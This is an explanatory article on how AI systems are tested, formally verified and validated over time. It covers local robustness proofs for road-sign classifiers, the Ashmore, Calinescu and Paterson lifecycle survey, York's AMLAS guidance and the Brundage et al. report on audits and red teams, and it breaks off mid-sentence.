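# Testing and formal verification in the ongoing validation of AI systems

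## What it means to verify and validate an AI system

Developers can check an AI system in two main ways. In empirical testing, they run it on chosen or sampled inputs and judge the outputs. In formal verification, they state a property mathematically and either prove that it holds for every input in a defined set or find an input that breaks it. Engineers used both methods on ordinary software and hardware long before anyone applied them to trained neural networks, and most of the vocabulary comes from that older work. Machine-learning researchers have since given one of the terms, "validation", a different meaning.

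### Two meanings of "validation"

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its stated requirements, while validating it means checking that it serves its intended purpose in its real conditions of use. The US standards institute NIST takes its definitions of both terms from the international standard ISO 9000:2015, and both require objective evidence. For *verification*, the evidence must show that the system fulfils its specified requirements, and for *validation*, that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, gives shorter definitions. Its *Verification (glossary)* entry says "The system was built right", and its *Validation (glossary)* entry says "The right system was built".

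Suppose a road-sign classifier for a self-driving car meets every line of its specification, but the specification leaves out the temporary signs at roadworks. The classifier passes verification, and only validation, which checks it against conditions on real roads, would catch the fault. According to Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, these definitions stay the same when part of the system is a trained model, though the methods have to change.

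Machine-learning developers use "validation" for a step in building the model. They hold back some of their data, test several versions of the model on it during training, and keep the settings that do best. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021), a survey of ways to show that machine learning is safe enough to use, distinguishes this step from validation in software engineering. According to a footnote in the survey, the development team does the machine-learning kind itself to calibrate the training, whereas validation in software engineering is an independent assessment of whether the system satisfies its intended users' needs.

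Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on deep-learning systems that diagnose disease from medical images. In 118 papers "validation" meant tuning alone, in 74 it meant testing the finished system, and in 9 it meant both. A tuning score overstates a model's performance because the developers chose the settings that raised it, and results on independent outside data tend to be lower, often by a lot. A doctor who takes "validated" in the everyday sense may therefore trust a system that nobody has properly tested.

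European law also uses "validation" in more than one sense. The EU's AI Act defines "validation data" as data for evaluating and tuning a model, and "testing data" as data for independent evaluation, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 3*. European rules for medical devices, however, use "validation" to mean evidence that a device suits its users' needs and intended uses, as *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* notes. Calling the developers' step "tuning" is clearer and leaves "validation" for the engineers' sense.

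### From a requirement to tests and a formal property

A requirement is a statement, usually in ordinary language, of what the system must do or avoid. The requirements for a trained component follow from those of the larger system. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a road sign classifier for a self-driving car intended for the UK. The car must obey the signs it passes, so the classifier must identify each sign correctly in any weather and light in which the car may drive.

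No one can check that sentence yet. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), the preprint of the same survey, uses the term "requirement encoding" for turning such a sentence into tests and mathematical properties, which requires knowledge of both the roads and the technology.

To test the classifier, engineers collect photographs of signs not used in training, label them by hand, run the classifier on them and count the errors. They have to choose a pass mark, since no trained classifier is right every time. They might require 99% accuracy overall and, separately, that no stop sign is read as a speed limit. They also have to match the photographs to the operating conditions, which are the inputs and surroundings the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. The frequencies matter because a test score is an average. If one photograph in a thousand shows snow and the car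 is driven in the Scottish Highlands every winter, the score will be a poor guide to how the car behaves there. Most test sets also need some deliberately difficult cases, such as faded signs or signs half hidden by a branch.

A formal property is a requirement written in mathematics, so that it is either true or false of a given system. Here the road-sign requirement runs into trouble. Nobody can write a formula that picks out, from all possible grids of pixels, exactly those that a driver would recognise as a stop sign. (With such a formula the car would hardly need a trained network.) Engineers therefore settle for something narrower that they can write down, and a common choice is local robustness. Let *x* be one particular image, as a list of pixel values, and *F*(*x*) the network's decision on it. The network is locally robust at *x*, for a chosen limit ε, if

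for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε, *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*).

The expression ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the list. All the pixels may change at once, each by up to ε, and the decision must stay the same.

Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, apply this to classifiers of German road signs. Their smallest images measure 30 by 30 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network takes 2,700 input numbers, and it classifies each image as one of 43 types of sign. With ε = 10, a colour value of 24 may become anything from 14 to 34, and every other value gets a range of the same width. The file given to the proof tool contains these ranges and the condition that some other type of sign scores at least as high as the original answer. Any input that satisfies all of this is a counterexample, meaning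 that the system violates the property for that input. If no such input exists, the property is true.

Local robustness captures only a small part of the requirement it came from. It covers only images close to one photograph. It also requires the network's decisions to be consistent with each other, not correct, so a network that answered "stop" to every image would satisfy it. Finally, a limit on pixel changes doesn't correspond to any particular change on the road and, according to the 2019 preprint, does little to indicate which real-world disturbances the system can tolerate. A formal property comes closer to the original requirement when the inputs are physical quantities. For example, an aircraft-maintenance network that estimates the remaining life of a part can be required to keep its estimate within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie within given ranges, which is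 close to what an engineer would have asked for in words.

Still, checking robustness can reveal weaknesses that an accuracy score does not show. Postovan and Erașcu wrote 45 robustness properties, using three networks, three images for each network and five values of ε, and entered them in a 2023 competition for proof tools. The most accurate network had classified 96.45% of German test images correctly. One tool found counterexamples to 39 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any. That tool found no counterexample for only six properties, so at least three of the nine with ε = 1, the smallest change tried, must have failed. Proof tools have improved since 2023, but the 39 counterexamples remain valid.

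### Sound tools and complete tools

The competition still runs every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds, report that it fails and supply a counterexample, or stop without an answer.

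A verification tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. Either quality is of little use without the other, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that guessed would settle every question.

Verification can take a long time. Kaulen ran a leading tool on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each property. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5% overall and more than 14% for one of the networks. Each of these properties is either true or false, but the tool did not determine which within the limit.

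Soundness is harder to confirm from outside. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare report of "proved" can't be checked so simply, and proof tools have bugs too. The competition therefore includes networks in which the designers have planted counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. If a tool reports that it has proved a property with a planted counterexample, its answer is known to be wrong. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one, which is fair given how much damage a false proof could do if someone relied on it.

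### Why a trained network is harder to check than ordinary code

The limits of testing were known long before neural networks became common. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs (about 18 quadrillion) would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". However, the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that when a program has few enough possible inputs, testing all of them does prove it correct.

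A road-sign classifier falls far outside that exception. For the single 30-by-30 image above, with ε = 10 and only whole-number values allowed, each of the 2,700 values has up to 21 settings. This makes up to 21²⁷⁰⁰ slight variations of one photograph, a number with more than 3,500 digits.

Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. This works for ordinary code because people wrote its structure deliberately. For example, if a program must sound an alarm above a certain temperature, a reviewer can find the line that compares the temperature with the limit and reason about whether it is correct.

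A trained network has no such line. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts many numbers until the errors on the training examples are small. Postovan and Erașcu's networks, which are compact by design, have between 905,000 and 1.8 million of these numbers, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a stop sign in fog". According to the 2019 preprint, developers therefore cannot trace a requirement through the design to the part that carries it out. The preprint also concludes that coverage, a measure of how much of a system a set of tests has exercised, loses much of its value when testers compute it in the usual way, from the branches of the code. Testing with a few images may run every line of the program that evaluates the network but reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

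Formal verification of a network uses only the structure of its arithmetic, layer by layer. That can be enough to prove local robustness, but it does not help with the earlier difficulty of stating what the network should do. In a survey that Pullum cites, engineers put this difficulty among the main problems of machine learning, since the right output for many inputs is hard or impossible to define. They also mentioned uncertainty about how a model will behave on untested data.

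Testing is still the stronger method in some respects. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that testing is less exhaustive than proof but can cover many more scenarios. For example, a tester can drive the car through real fog, even though no one has a formula for it. If the test cases are a fair sample of the operating conditions, testers can also use the results to estimate how often the system fails, with a margin of error that depends on the number of tests.

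### Why one assessment before release is not enough

Both a test result and a proof apply to one version of a system under stated conditions, and all of that can change.

When developers retrain a model, the numbers inside the network change, so earlier proofs and test scores apply only to the old version. The new version may handle new cases better but some old ones worse. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), therefore calls for evaluating a retrained model under both the previous conditions and the newly observed ones.

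The use of a system can also spread to new places, as when a manufacturer that sells a car in Germany starts selling it in Belgium or China. Postovan and Erașcu's best network for German signs scored 96.45% on those signs, but 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese ones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those used to train and test it. The figures understate the problem, because the researchers had removed the sign types with no German counterpart, leaving only 23 of the 62 Belgian types and 15 of the 58 Chinese types. A car on a Belgian road would also meet the other types, for which the network has no correct answer available.

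Surroundings can also change while the product and its users stay where they are, as when road authorities introduce new signs or camera lenses get scratched. The National Academies committee was certain that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. It said that for some 70 years the Air Force had put aircraft through development testing and then operational testing before clearing them for use. The committee judged that this sequence fails for AI, where testing has to continue in service.

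Ongoing validation means repeating the assessment after release and whenever the system, its use or its surroundings change. It involves monitoring the system in operation and deciding in advance which changes require a new assessment.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well testing and proof work for AI, and they do not carry equal weight. Literature overviews show which methods exist and where researchers see gaps, but they go out of date quickly. Statistical theory determines what conclusions a given number of tests can support, provided that its assumptions hold. Controlled tests measure how trained models respond when researchers vary one thing at a time, usually under tidier conditions than in real use. A mathematical proof is conclusive only for the property it proves. Competitions compare proof tools on the same tasks and on hardware of equal cost, though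 the tasks are ones that researchers judged to be solvable or nearly so. Case reports describe in detail how a single real system was checked, but how far their lessons apply to other systems is often unclear. Observing a system in service provides the evidence closest to what validation is meant to establish, but only after people have begun to depend on the system.

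## The survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* surveys methods for producing evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. Rob Ashmore worked at the UK government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson worked at the University of York. They released a preprint in May 2019, and the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published the final version in 2021. Ashmore did the research as a visiting fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a York research programme that partly funded the survey and later based engineering guidance on it.

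*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* is about systems in which an error can injure someone. Using machine learning in such a system requires an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the 2019 preprint, earlier surveys each covered a narrower topic, such as testing and proof for deep neural networks, or safe ways to train a system by trial and error. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson instead followed a component from the first collection of data to its operation inside a product, drawing on the research literature and on more than 15 projects of the York programme.

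### The four stages

The survey divides a component's life into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Developers repeat these stages because a model that fails verification needs more data, more training or both. For each stage, the survey describes what developers do, the qualities the result should have, the methods that help, and the problems that remain unsolved. The authors declined to rank the 35 unsolved problems because their importance depends on how the component is used.

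**Data management** covers collecting samples, cleaning and labelling them, adding artificial ones where real ones are scarce, and analysing the data. It produces one data set for the developers and a separate one for verification. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A set containing only German road signs is not relevant to a car for UK roads. A set of animal photographs is incomplete if one species always appears against the same background, since a model may then learn the background. Balance concerns the number of samples of each kind, while faulty sensors and wrong labels reduce accuracy. The right label can be hard to decide, for example when a person walking astride a bicycle could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The survey classes relevance as a matter of validation, since it concerns real-world behaviour, and the other three qualities as matters of verification.

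To judge whether data are complete, the survey distinguishes four sets of inputs:

- The input domain, *I*, contains every input the software can accept. For a road-sign network that takes 30-by-30-pixel images, it includes every possible grid of coloured dots, almost all of them meaningless.
- The operational domain, *O*, contains the inputs the model may receive in its intended surroundings. An image taken with a fly on the camera lens belongs here.
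- The failure domain, *F*, contains the inputs it may receive when some other part of the system has failed. An image taken through a cracked lens belongs here.
- The adversarial domain, *A*, contains the inputs it may receive from an attacker, including images with small changes chosen to cause a wrong answer.

*O*, *F* and *A* all lie inside *I* and can overlap. This division makes it easier to say what a test score covers. A high score on photographs of clean signs in daylight is evidence about part of *O*, but little evidence about cracked lenses or attackers. For *O*, experts can list the weather and lighting a car will meet, but there is no accepted measure of how much of the domain a data set covers. For *F*, engineers can work through the system's design and ask how each failure would change the image, but they will usually have to create those images artificially because staging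 real failures is expensive and sometimes dangerous. For *A*, they can try every known attack, but unknown attacks remain untested.

In **model learning**, developers choose a type of model, train it and adjust the training settings. The model should perform well by measures that matter in use, and it should be robust, reusable and interpretable. "Robust" is broader here than in local robustness, because the model should also cope with flooded roads and failed sensors. The survey found many methods for improving performance and robustness but few for reuse and interpretation. A developer who starts from a model trained for another task may inherit its faults, and the survey's list of unsolved problems includes showing that an existing model is free of faults.

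### Verification: three activities and three demands

Verification should produce auditable evidence that the model will still meet its requirements on inputs absent from its training data. The first of its three activities is the requirement encoding described earlier. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson argue that someone independent should take a fresh look at the requirements at this point. Otherwise the same misunderstanding can affect the training data, the training objective and the tests, and the model will pass them despite it.

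In test-based verification, testers use the separate verification data to re-examine the performance and robustness that the developers reported. This data can include awkward cases that would have been unsuitable for training. Testers must also check whether the tests cover the input domain well enough. The tests should be repeatable so that the team can see whether the next version has improved.

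The remaining activity is formal verification. The survey calls the result "irrefutable evidence", which is a fair description of evidence that the model satisfies the property, but too strong for evidence that it meets the requirement behind that property. When a property fails, developers can use the counterexample to revise the data or retrain the model.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* then sets three demands that the evidence from these activities should meet.

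The evidence should be *comprehensive*, which means it has to cover every requirement, all the operating conditions, and the qualities demanded at earlier stages, such as the completeness of the training data.

Verification should be *contextually relevant*, meaning that each test or property should correspond to something meaningful in the system's use. For a self-driving car, robustness to a change in image contrast is less important than robustness to a change in the weather.

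Verification results should be *comprehensible* to everyone who has to act on them, from the people preparing data to the regulator. They should make the assumptions and limits clear, and a report of a failure should contain enough information for someone to correct the cause. In one of the survey's examples, a method collects a classifier's failures in a table, with columns for features such as the car model, the surroundings and the brightness. An engineer can use the table to work out that the model misses white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads, and then photograph more scenes like that.

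A test or proof can meet one of these demands without meeting another. For example, a local robustness proof covers every small pixel change but has little contextual relevance, while a photograph taken in real fog is highly relevant but covers only one case.

### Nineteen methods and eight unsolved problems

The survey's table of verification methods has 19 entries, which fall roughly into five groups.

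| Purpose | Methods |
|---|---|
| Planning tests | Independent derivation of test cases; normal tests and tests meant to provoke failures; combinatorial testing |
| Measuring coverage | Coverage of the data; coverage of the model |
| Producing test inputs | Simulation; guided fuzzing (semi-random inputs aimed at particular paths through the model); synthetic data, such as road images with added fog; images from a generative network; new examples built around known failures |
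| Proof | SMT solvers; abstract interpretation; a verifier for random forests (models made of many decision trees); verification of machine-learning libraries; probabilistic verification |
| Other checks | Unwanted bias; effects of wrong outputs on the whole system; the model's confidence levels; how well people can interpret the model |

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson conclude that testing methods outnumber formal ones. They add that testing methods work on any type of model, while the few formal methods are largely confined to neural networks and are too abstract to help much with contextual relevance or comprehensibility. Most of the 19 methods support comprehensiveness, but these other two requirements are poorly supported.

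The conclusion about context and comprehension seems well founded, since the same difficulty appears in trying to turn "recognise a stop sign" into a formula. The other conclusions need some qualification. A count of methods is a crude measure, because SMT solvers and abstract interpretation get one line each, though each is a whole family of proof tools, while testing is split into narrower entries. Some of the testing methods also work only on certain kinds of model. DeepTest, the tool that adds artificial fog to road images, chooses its tests by how many of a network's neurons they activate, so it needs a neural network.

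The claim about formal methods was also already becoming outdated when the survey was published. The 2021 text cites proof methods for nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and Bayesian network classifiers, none of which appear in the preprint, and mentions newer tools that handle larger neural networks. But the table has the same 19 entries as in 2019, and the summary still describes formal methods as largely restricted to neural networks.

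Eight problems in verification remain open in the survey, numbered MV01 to MV08:

- **MV01, typical errors.** Testers of ordinary software know from decades of experience which mistakes to look for, such as numbers too large for their storage, but for machine learning they know only a few and often cannot detect or correct them.
- **MV02, coverage.** Researchers can measure how much of a model or data set the tests exercise, but they have not shown what a given level of coverage is worth, so nobody can set a pass mark.
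- **MV03, other types of model.** Most proof methods apply to neural networks; the 2021 version calls the problem of extending them to other models "underexplored", where the preprint simply called it open.
- **MV04, from requirements to model features.** Engineers lack a dependable way to link a requirement about the world, such as coping with rain, to the numbers a model works on.
- **MV05, synthetic tests.** Tools that generate realistic test images exist for driving, and there is no general framework for building them in other fields.
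- **MV06, reinforcement learning.** When a system learns by trial and error without an expert's model of its surroundings, engineers struggle to match its internal states to real situations, and so to write meaningful properties about them.
- **MV07, using counterexamples.** A slightly altered image that changes a network's answer proves that a fault exists, but developers cannot easily tell from it what to repair.
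- **MV08, using failures in training.** Verification results can guide the collection of more data, but no general method exists for deciding from them how to change the type of model or the training settings.

MV04 is arguably the most important problem for anyone comparing testing with proof. It concerns which property to prove, so faster proof tools would not solve it. More work on tools can, however, steadily reduce MV03.

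### Deployment

The last stage covers fitting the model into the wider system, monitoring it and updating it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* distinguishes four kinds of monitoring. Engineers can monitor the model's inputs, for example by checking that they are within acceptable bounds. They can monitor the environment, to see whether the assumptions made during development still hold. They can monitor the model's internals, since outside disturbances sometimes change the state of a chip. And they can monitor the outputs, by running a simpler, more dependable component alongside the model.

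A deployed model should be fit for purpose, tolerable and adaptable. Fitness for purpose depends on the system that contains the model, so the same model may be fit for one product and unfit for another. Even a change of hardware between testing and use can alter its accuracy, if the new chip stores numbers differently. The term "tolerable", which was "tolerated" in the preprint, reflects Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's view that it is usually unreasonable to expect a trained model to be as reliable as ordinary components. The wider system must therefore be able to detect an occasional wrong output and substitute something safe. "Adaptable" refers to how easily developers can change the model once it is in service.

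The survey lists six open problems for this stage, MD01 to MD06. MD01 is detecting distribution shift in time, which is hard because most methods need many new inputs to recognise it. The survey also lists some easily overlooked causes of shift, including failed sensors and people who change their behaviour in response to the model. MD02 is deciding what to record for accident investigators, how often, and how long to keep it. MD03 is finding a trustworthy measure of the model's confidence in each output. MD04 is designing a safety monitor that prevents harm without blocking so much that the model is no longer useful. MD05 concerns systems that combine several models in the hope that they will not all fail together. If the developers trained the models on the same data, nobody knows how independent their errors are. MD06 is managing different versions across a fleet when a manufacturer has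 many copies in service.

In the 2019 preprint, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson wrote that a model's output must be explainable if the model is to be used in a safety-critical system. In the final version, from 2021, they wrote only that this may be necessary, for example to support an investigation after an incident.

Only two of the 12 methods in the deployment table support updating. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson suggested that this may reflect the market at the time, when few if any manufacturers had large numbers of autonomous systems in operation. They judged that methods for updating a model with data from its own operation were scarce and typically could not provide the assurance that safety-critical use requires. This is probably the survey's most significant finding for ongoing validation, because the methods were weakest at handling changes to systems that had already been approved.

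### What the lifecycle view shows and what it misses

Because the survey is organised by lifecycle, it shows how much a verification result depends on earlier stages, which a survey of testing methods alone could easily leave out. One of its examples is a medical data set in which patients already diagnosed with a disease have distinctive identification numbers. A model can learn to predict the disease from these numbers. If the test data come from the same records, the model will score well in testing and then fail with new patients. Somebody has to find this fault by examining the data, because neither a larger test set from the same source nor a robustness proof would expose it.

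The arrangement also treats testing and proof as sources of evidence for one argument, subject to the same three demands. This is more useful than asking which is better in general, but the survey gives little help in deciding how much of each a project needs. It has no scale for comparing a proof of a narrow property with a large but incomplete set of tests, and it lists trade-offs between the demands as a further open problem. For instance, making a model explainable might give an attacker useful information.

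Two omissions limit the survey's use today. First, it excludes the complete assurance of the overall system as too large a subject, though its account of deployment touches on it. For example, a sign classifier may meet every requirement while the car still brakes too late. Second, it omits general-purpose models, such as language models, which developers build for many tasks rather than one specified function. The survey concentrates on components such as classifiers. Its stages begin with requirements derived from a known system, and its tests need expected results set in advance. A language model accepts almost any text for almost any purpose, so the boundary of *O* is hard to draw, and for many requests nobody can write down the right answer beforehand. The problem of inherited faults still applies to these models, since any company that builds a product on someone else's model faces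 it.

### York's later guidance

The York programme soon turned the survey into practical guidance. *Verification of the learned model*, a page on the programme's website by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, sets out the same activities and requirements for the verification stage as the survey.

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) uses the survey's demands as headings in a reusable argument. For each demand, the developers state a claim, list the activities that support it and attach the evidence. In one example, the requirement is that small scratches on a camera lens should not greatly affect accuracy. The developers make this measurable by requiring an accuracy of at least 0.98 with a scratch of no more than 1 mm. To produce the evidence, engineers scratch a lens in a laboratory and then take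 the test pictures. The paper also calls for an assurance team to compile a verification data set by looking for rare and difficult cases. The developers do not see this data set until the final model is ready.

Another of the paper's examples works less well. It requires the component to keep operating when an attacker supplies the inputs. The measurable version is that a small change to any given input should not alter the result, and the evidence is a mathematical guarantee. No useful classifier could meet this condition as written. If a classifier answers "stop" to some images and "speed limit" to others, its answer must change somewhere between them, and two nearly identical images on either side of that boundary will get different results. A proof can establish robustness around chosen images, or across a region well away from such boundaries, but the condition covers every input. The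 slip is small, but it shows how easily a requirement can be worded more broadly than what a tool has proved.

Picardi and colleagues describe testing as the most common approach to verification and let the assurance team choose the combination of testing and proof. They thought deployment needed further research, and at the time they did not expect safety-critical systems to use models that keep learning during operation.

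The fullest guidance is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published in February 2021. Calinescu was also a co-author, and Ashmore reviewed a draft. AMLAS keeps the survey's four stages and adds two before them. Engineers first work out how the component could contribute to a hazard in the larger system, then turn that into safety requirements for the model. For example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians there in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a person may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

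Hawkins and colleagues turn the survey's four demands on data into compulsory headings. To show why balance matters, they cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. With an explicit requirement for balance, the developers would have had to address this before training.

AMLAS is stricter than the survey on verification. Developers must carry out at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, by testing, formal proof or both, and must justify the combination. If they use proof, they must also explain in writing why the formal property adequately represents the requirement. This is a procedural answer to MV04. Developers must say whether a property defined on pixels represents a requirement about rain, but AMLAS does not show them how to connect the two. Its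 more favourable examples of proof come from aircraft collision avoidance, where the property concerns the system's advice within a defined range of flight conditions.

AMLAS also requires developers to repeat the deployment stage, including the tests of the complete system, whenever they update the component. They must record assumptions such as "daylight only", monitor them in operation and plan what happens when they no longer hold. In one example, the car measures the light level and returns control to the driver if it drops too low. These requirements fill part of the gap that the survey found in updating, though they prescribe a process more than they offer new methods.

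Other engineers have applied the guidance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. It follows the AMLAS process, which yields 34 pieces of safety evidence. This published example shows that a team can complete the process, but only records from service could show whether doing so makes accidents rarer.

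Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson intended their lifecycle to apply to supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, while the AMLAS guidance is narrower and mainly addresses models that developers train once on labelled examples before release. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), researchers at York concluded that AMLAS does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, and adapted it. Their example was a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision.

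York has also published guidance on the whole system, which the survey set aside. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, an eight-stage process that covers the autonomous system and its environment at a higher level than AMLAS. Engineers who follow both make one safety case for the trained component and another for the system that contains it.

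## The report by Brundage and colleagues, and later overviews

York's guidance helps a developer build the case that a system is safe. Customers, regulators and competitors then have to decide whether to believe that case, usually without access to the model, the data or the tests. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to give these outsiders better evidence than the developer's word. The report came out in April 2020, a year after a workshop that some of its authors organised. Its 59 authors included many academics and staff of OpenAI, Google and Intel, but those other than the lead authors did not necessarily endorse every part.

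### Checking what developers claim

An engineer verifies a model by comparing it with its requirements. Brundage and colleagues use "verify" more loosely, to mean using evidence and arguments to assess whether a developer's claim is likely to be true. The claim must be falsifiable, but verifying it doesn't require certainty. They distinguish this sense from formal verification in a footnote.

Some of the claims Brundage and colleagues discuss are about a model, for example that it copes with distribution shift. Others are about the company, for example that it follows its own rules on the use of data. Testing or formally verifying the model would not settle claims about the company. They also concede that developers' claims are often too vague to assess, and one of their own examples, a promise to act in line with society's interests, is too vague as well.

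The report recommends ten mechanisms. Four are institutional: third-party audits, red-team exercises, bounties for finding bias and safety faults, and sharing information about AI incidents. Three concern software: audit trails (records of how a system was developed and used), research into why models give the outputs they do, and machine learning that protects private data. The other three concern hardware: security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics' computing power. Formal verification is not among the ten, but Brundage and colleagues discuss it briefly alongside the software mechanisms and at length in an appendix.

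### Audits, red teams and bounties

In an audit, an assessor compares an organisation's conduct with principles, regulations or norms. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside auditors secure access to information that a company has good reason not to publish, such as trade secrets and personal data. The auditors can then report whether the company's claims are accurate without revealing the details. They could examine, among other things, how thoroughly and by what methods the company tested a system for safety. For example, if a company reports 99% accuracy for a road-sign classifier, an auditor with access to the training data, unlike a customer who sees only the score, can check whether it contains any of the test photographs.

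In 2020, AI auditing had no established techniques. The report suggests borrowing assurance cases from other industries, in particular the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, which is common in aviation, nuclear power and defence. The evidence can come from testing, formal analysis, the design or earlier experience, and an explicit argument has to connect it to the claim. For the road-sign classifier, the claim might be that it is accurate enough for UK roads, and the evidence might be a test score. The argument would then be an explanation of why the test photographs represent UK roads, which an auditor could reject even after accepting the score.

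The report left open who should do the work. It considered a body with government-backed powers to impose sanctions, several agencies within a government, private expert organisations, and a company's own auditors if the company publishes their results. It also left open who should pay. One idea was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the required level of safety and private organisations compete to design and carry out the oversight. The report recommended only that a task force study the options.

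A red team looks for flaws in a system by adopting an attacker's mindset and methods. Developers often fail to foresee how their own system could go wrong or be misused, and people who did not build it may foresee these problems more easily. Companies had borrowed the practice from computer security, and Brundage and colleagues judged that it was still at an early stage in AI, partly because few developers had the relevant expertise. They suggested that specialists from different organisations form a shared community, which would spread the cost and help smaller companies. They warned in a footnote that if every red team works in the same way, all may miss the same faults, and developers may feel safer than they should.

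Red teaming can show that a fault exists, but it is a poor guide to how often the fault will occur, because a red team looks for the inputs most likely to cause trouble. Testers who want a failure rate instead choose inputs that match the operating conditions. If a red team finds nothing, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked skill, time or access.

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who report security bugs, and the report proposes doing the same for bias and safety faults in AI. At the time, outsiders who found such faults often had no formal way to report them and turned to social media or the press. The report cites a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who found racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Finding the bias took substantial analysis, and a bounty might encourage more people to attempt such work.

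Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with security bugs is imperfect. A biased model may have no ready fix, though they argue that a company might still pay for the report because accurate documentation of the fault helps users. A company also has to decide how serious each fault is and avoid rewarding people for the wrong work. A system that attracts few reports may not deserve much confidence, because too few people may be looking for faults.

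Machine learning can also do some of the testing. In adaptive stress testing, a program uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure in a given scenario. Engineers have applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance software. The authors consider it more practical than formal verification in some cases, though it cannot give the same guarantee. It searches for likely failures, which engineers have good reason to repair first, whereas a proof tool's counterexample may be an input that never occurs in use.

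### The appendix on formal verification

Brundage and colleagues describe formal verification as often compulsory in safety-critical industries, where it gives guarantees that testing typically cannot. For machine learning they judged the techniques to be "still in their infancy" and identified three obstacles:

- **Properties are hard to state.** It is not always clear what a model should output for a given input, and a model may behave differently in the field than it did in testing. Researchers therefore have to rethink the kinds of property they used for ordinary software.
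- **Some systems are hard to model mathematically.** A proof tool works within a particular branch of mathematics, and a system may contain parts that do not fit. For example, a tool limited to straight-line relationships can only approximate a network that uses smooth curves.
- **Real models are too large.** Most were bigger than the tools of 2020 could handle. Tools have since improved, but the largest language models are still far out of reach.

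One response to the difficulty of stating properties was to invent one that suits machine learning, called pointwise or local robustness. According to the appendix, neither this property nor the techniques for proving it were mature enough to support claims about a system's function, dependability or security.

The other response was to keep traditional properties, write them as constraints and give them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them. According to the appendix, this works only for well-specified and fairly tractable systems, and experts have to work out new properties for each field. This approach was therefore of little help with images and language.

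Brundage and colleagues drew their criticism of pointwise robustness from TIGARS, a project on self-driving vehicles that the safety consultancy Adelard ran with universities in London and Japan and the Japanese company Witz. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) conclude that pointwise robustness provides no evidence that an autonomous system as a whole is robust. They add that some vision algorithms may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, although researchers could in principle state suitable properties for other components, such as route planners.

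Their conclusion about robustness is fair for a successful proof but too broad for a failed one. If a barely visible change makes a network misread a stop sign, engineers have learned something about the vehicle, even if that exact change is unlikely on a road.

The two publications are also less independent than they look. Heidy Khlaaf of Adelard was an author of both, and York's Assuring Autonomy programme partly funded both TIGARS and the Ashmore survey. The conclusion in all three that proof was immature in 2020 may well be right, but it should not count as three separate findings.

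### Faults in the code around the model

The appendix gives a more optimistic assessment of verifying the ordinary software used to build and run a model. In one project it cites, researchers used an interactive proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks each step, to write a machine-learning system and prove that their implementation was free of errors.

Another example comes from TIGARS. Bloomfield and colleagues examined the code of YOLO, a widely used open-source program that finds objects in images, with a static-analysis tool. Such a tool looks for faults in a program's code without running the program. It reported four kinds:

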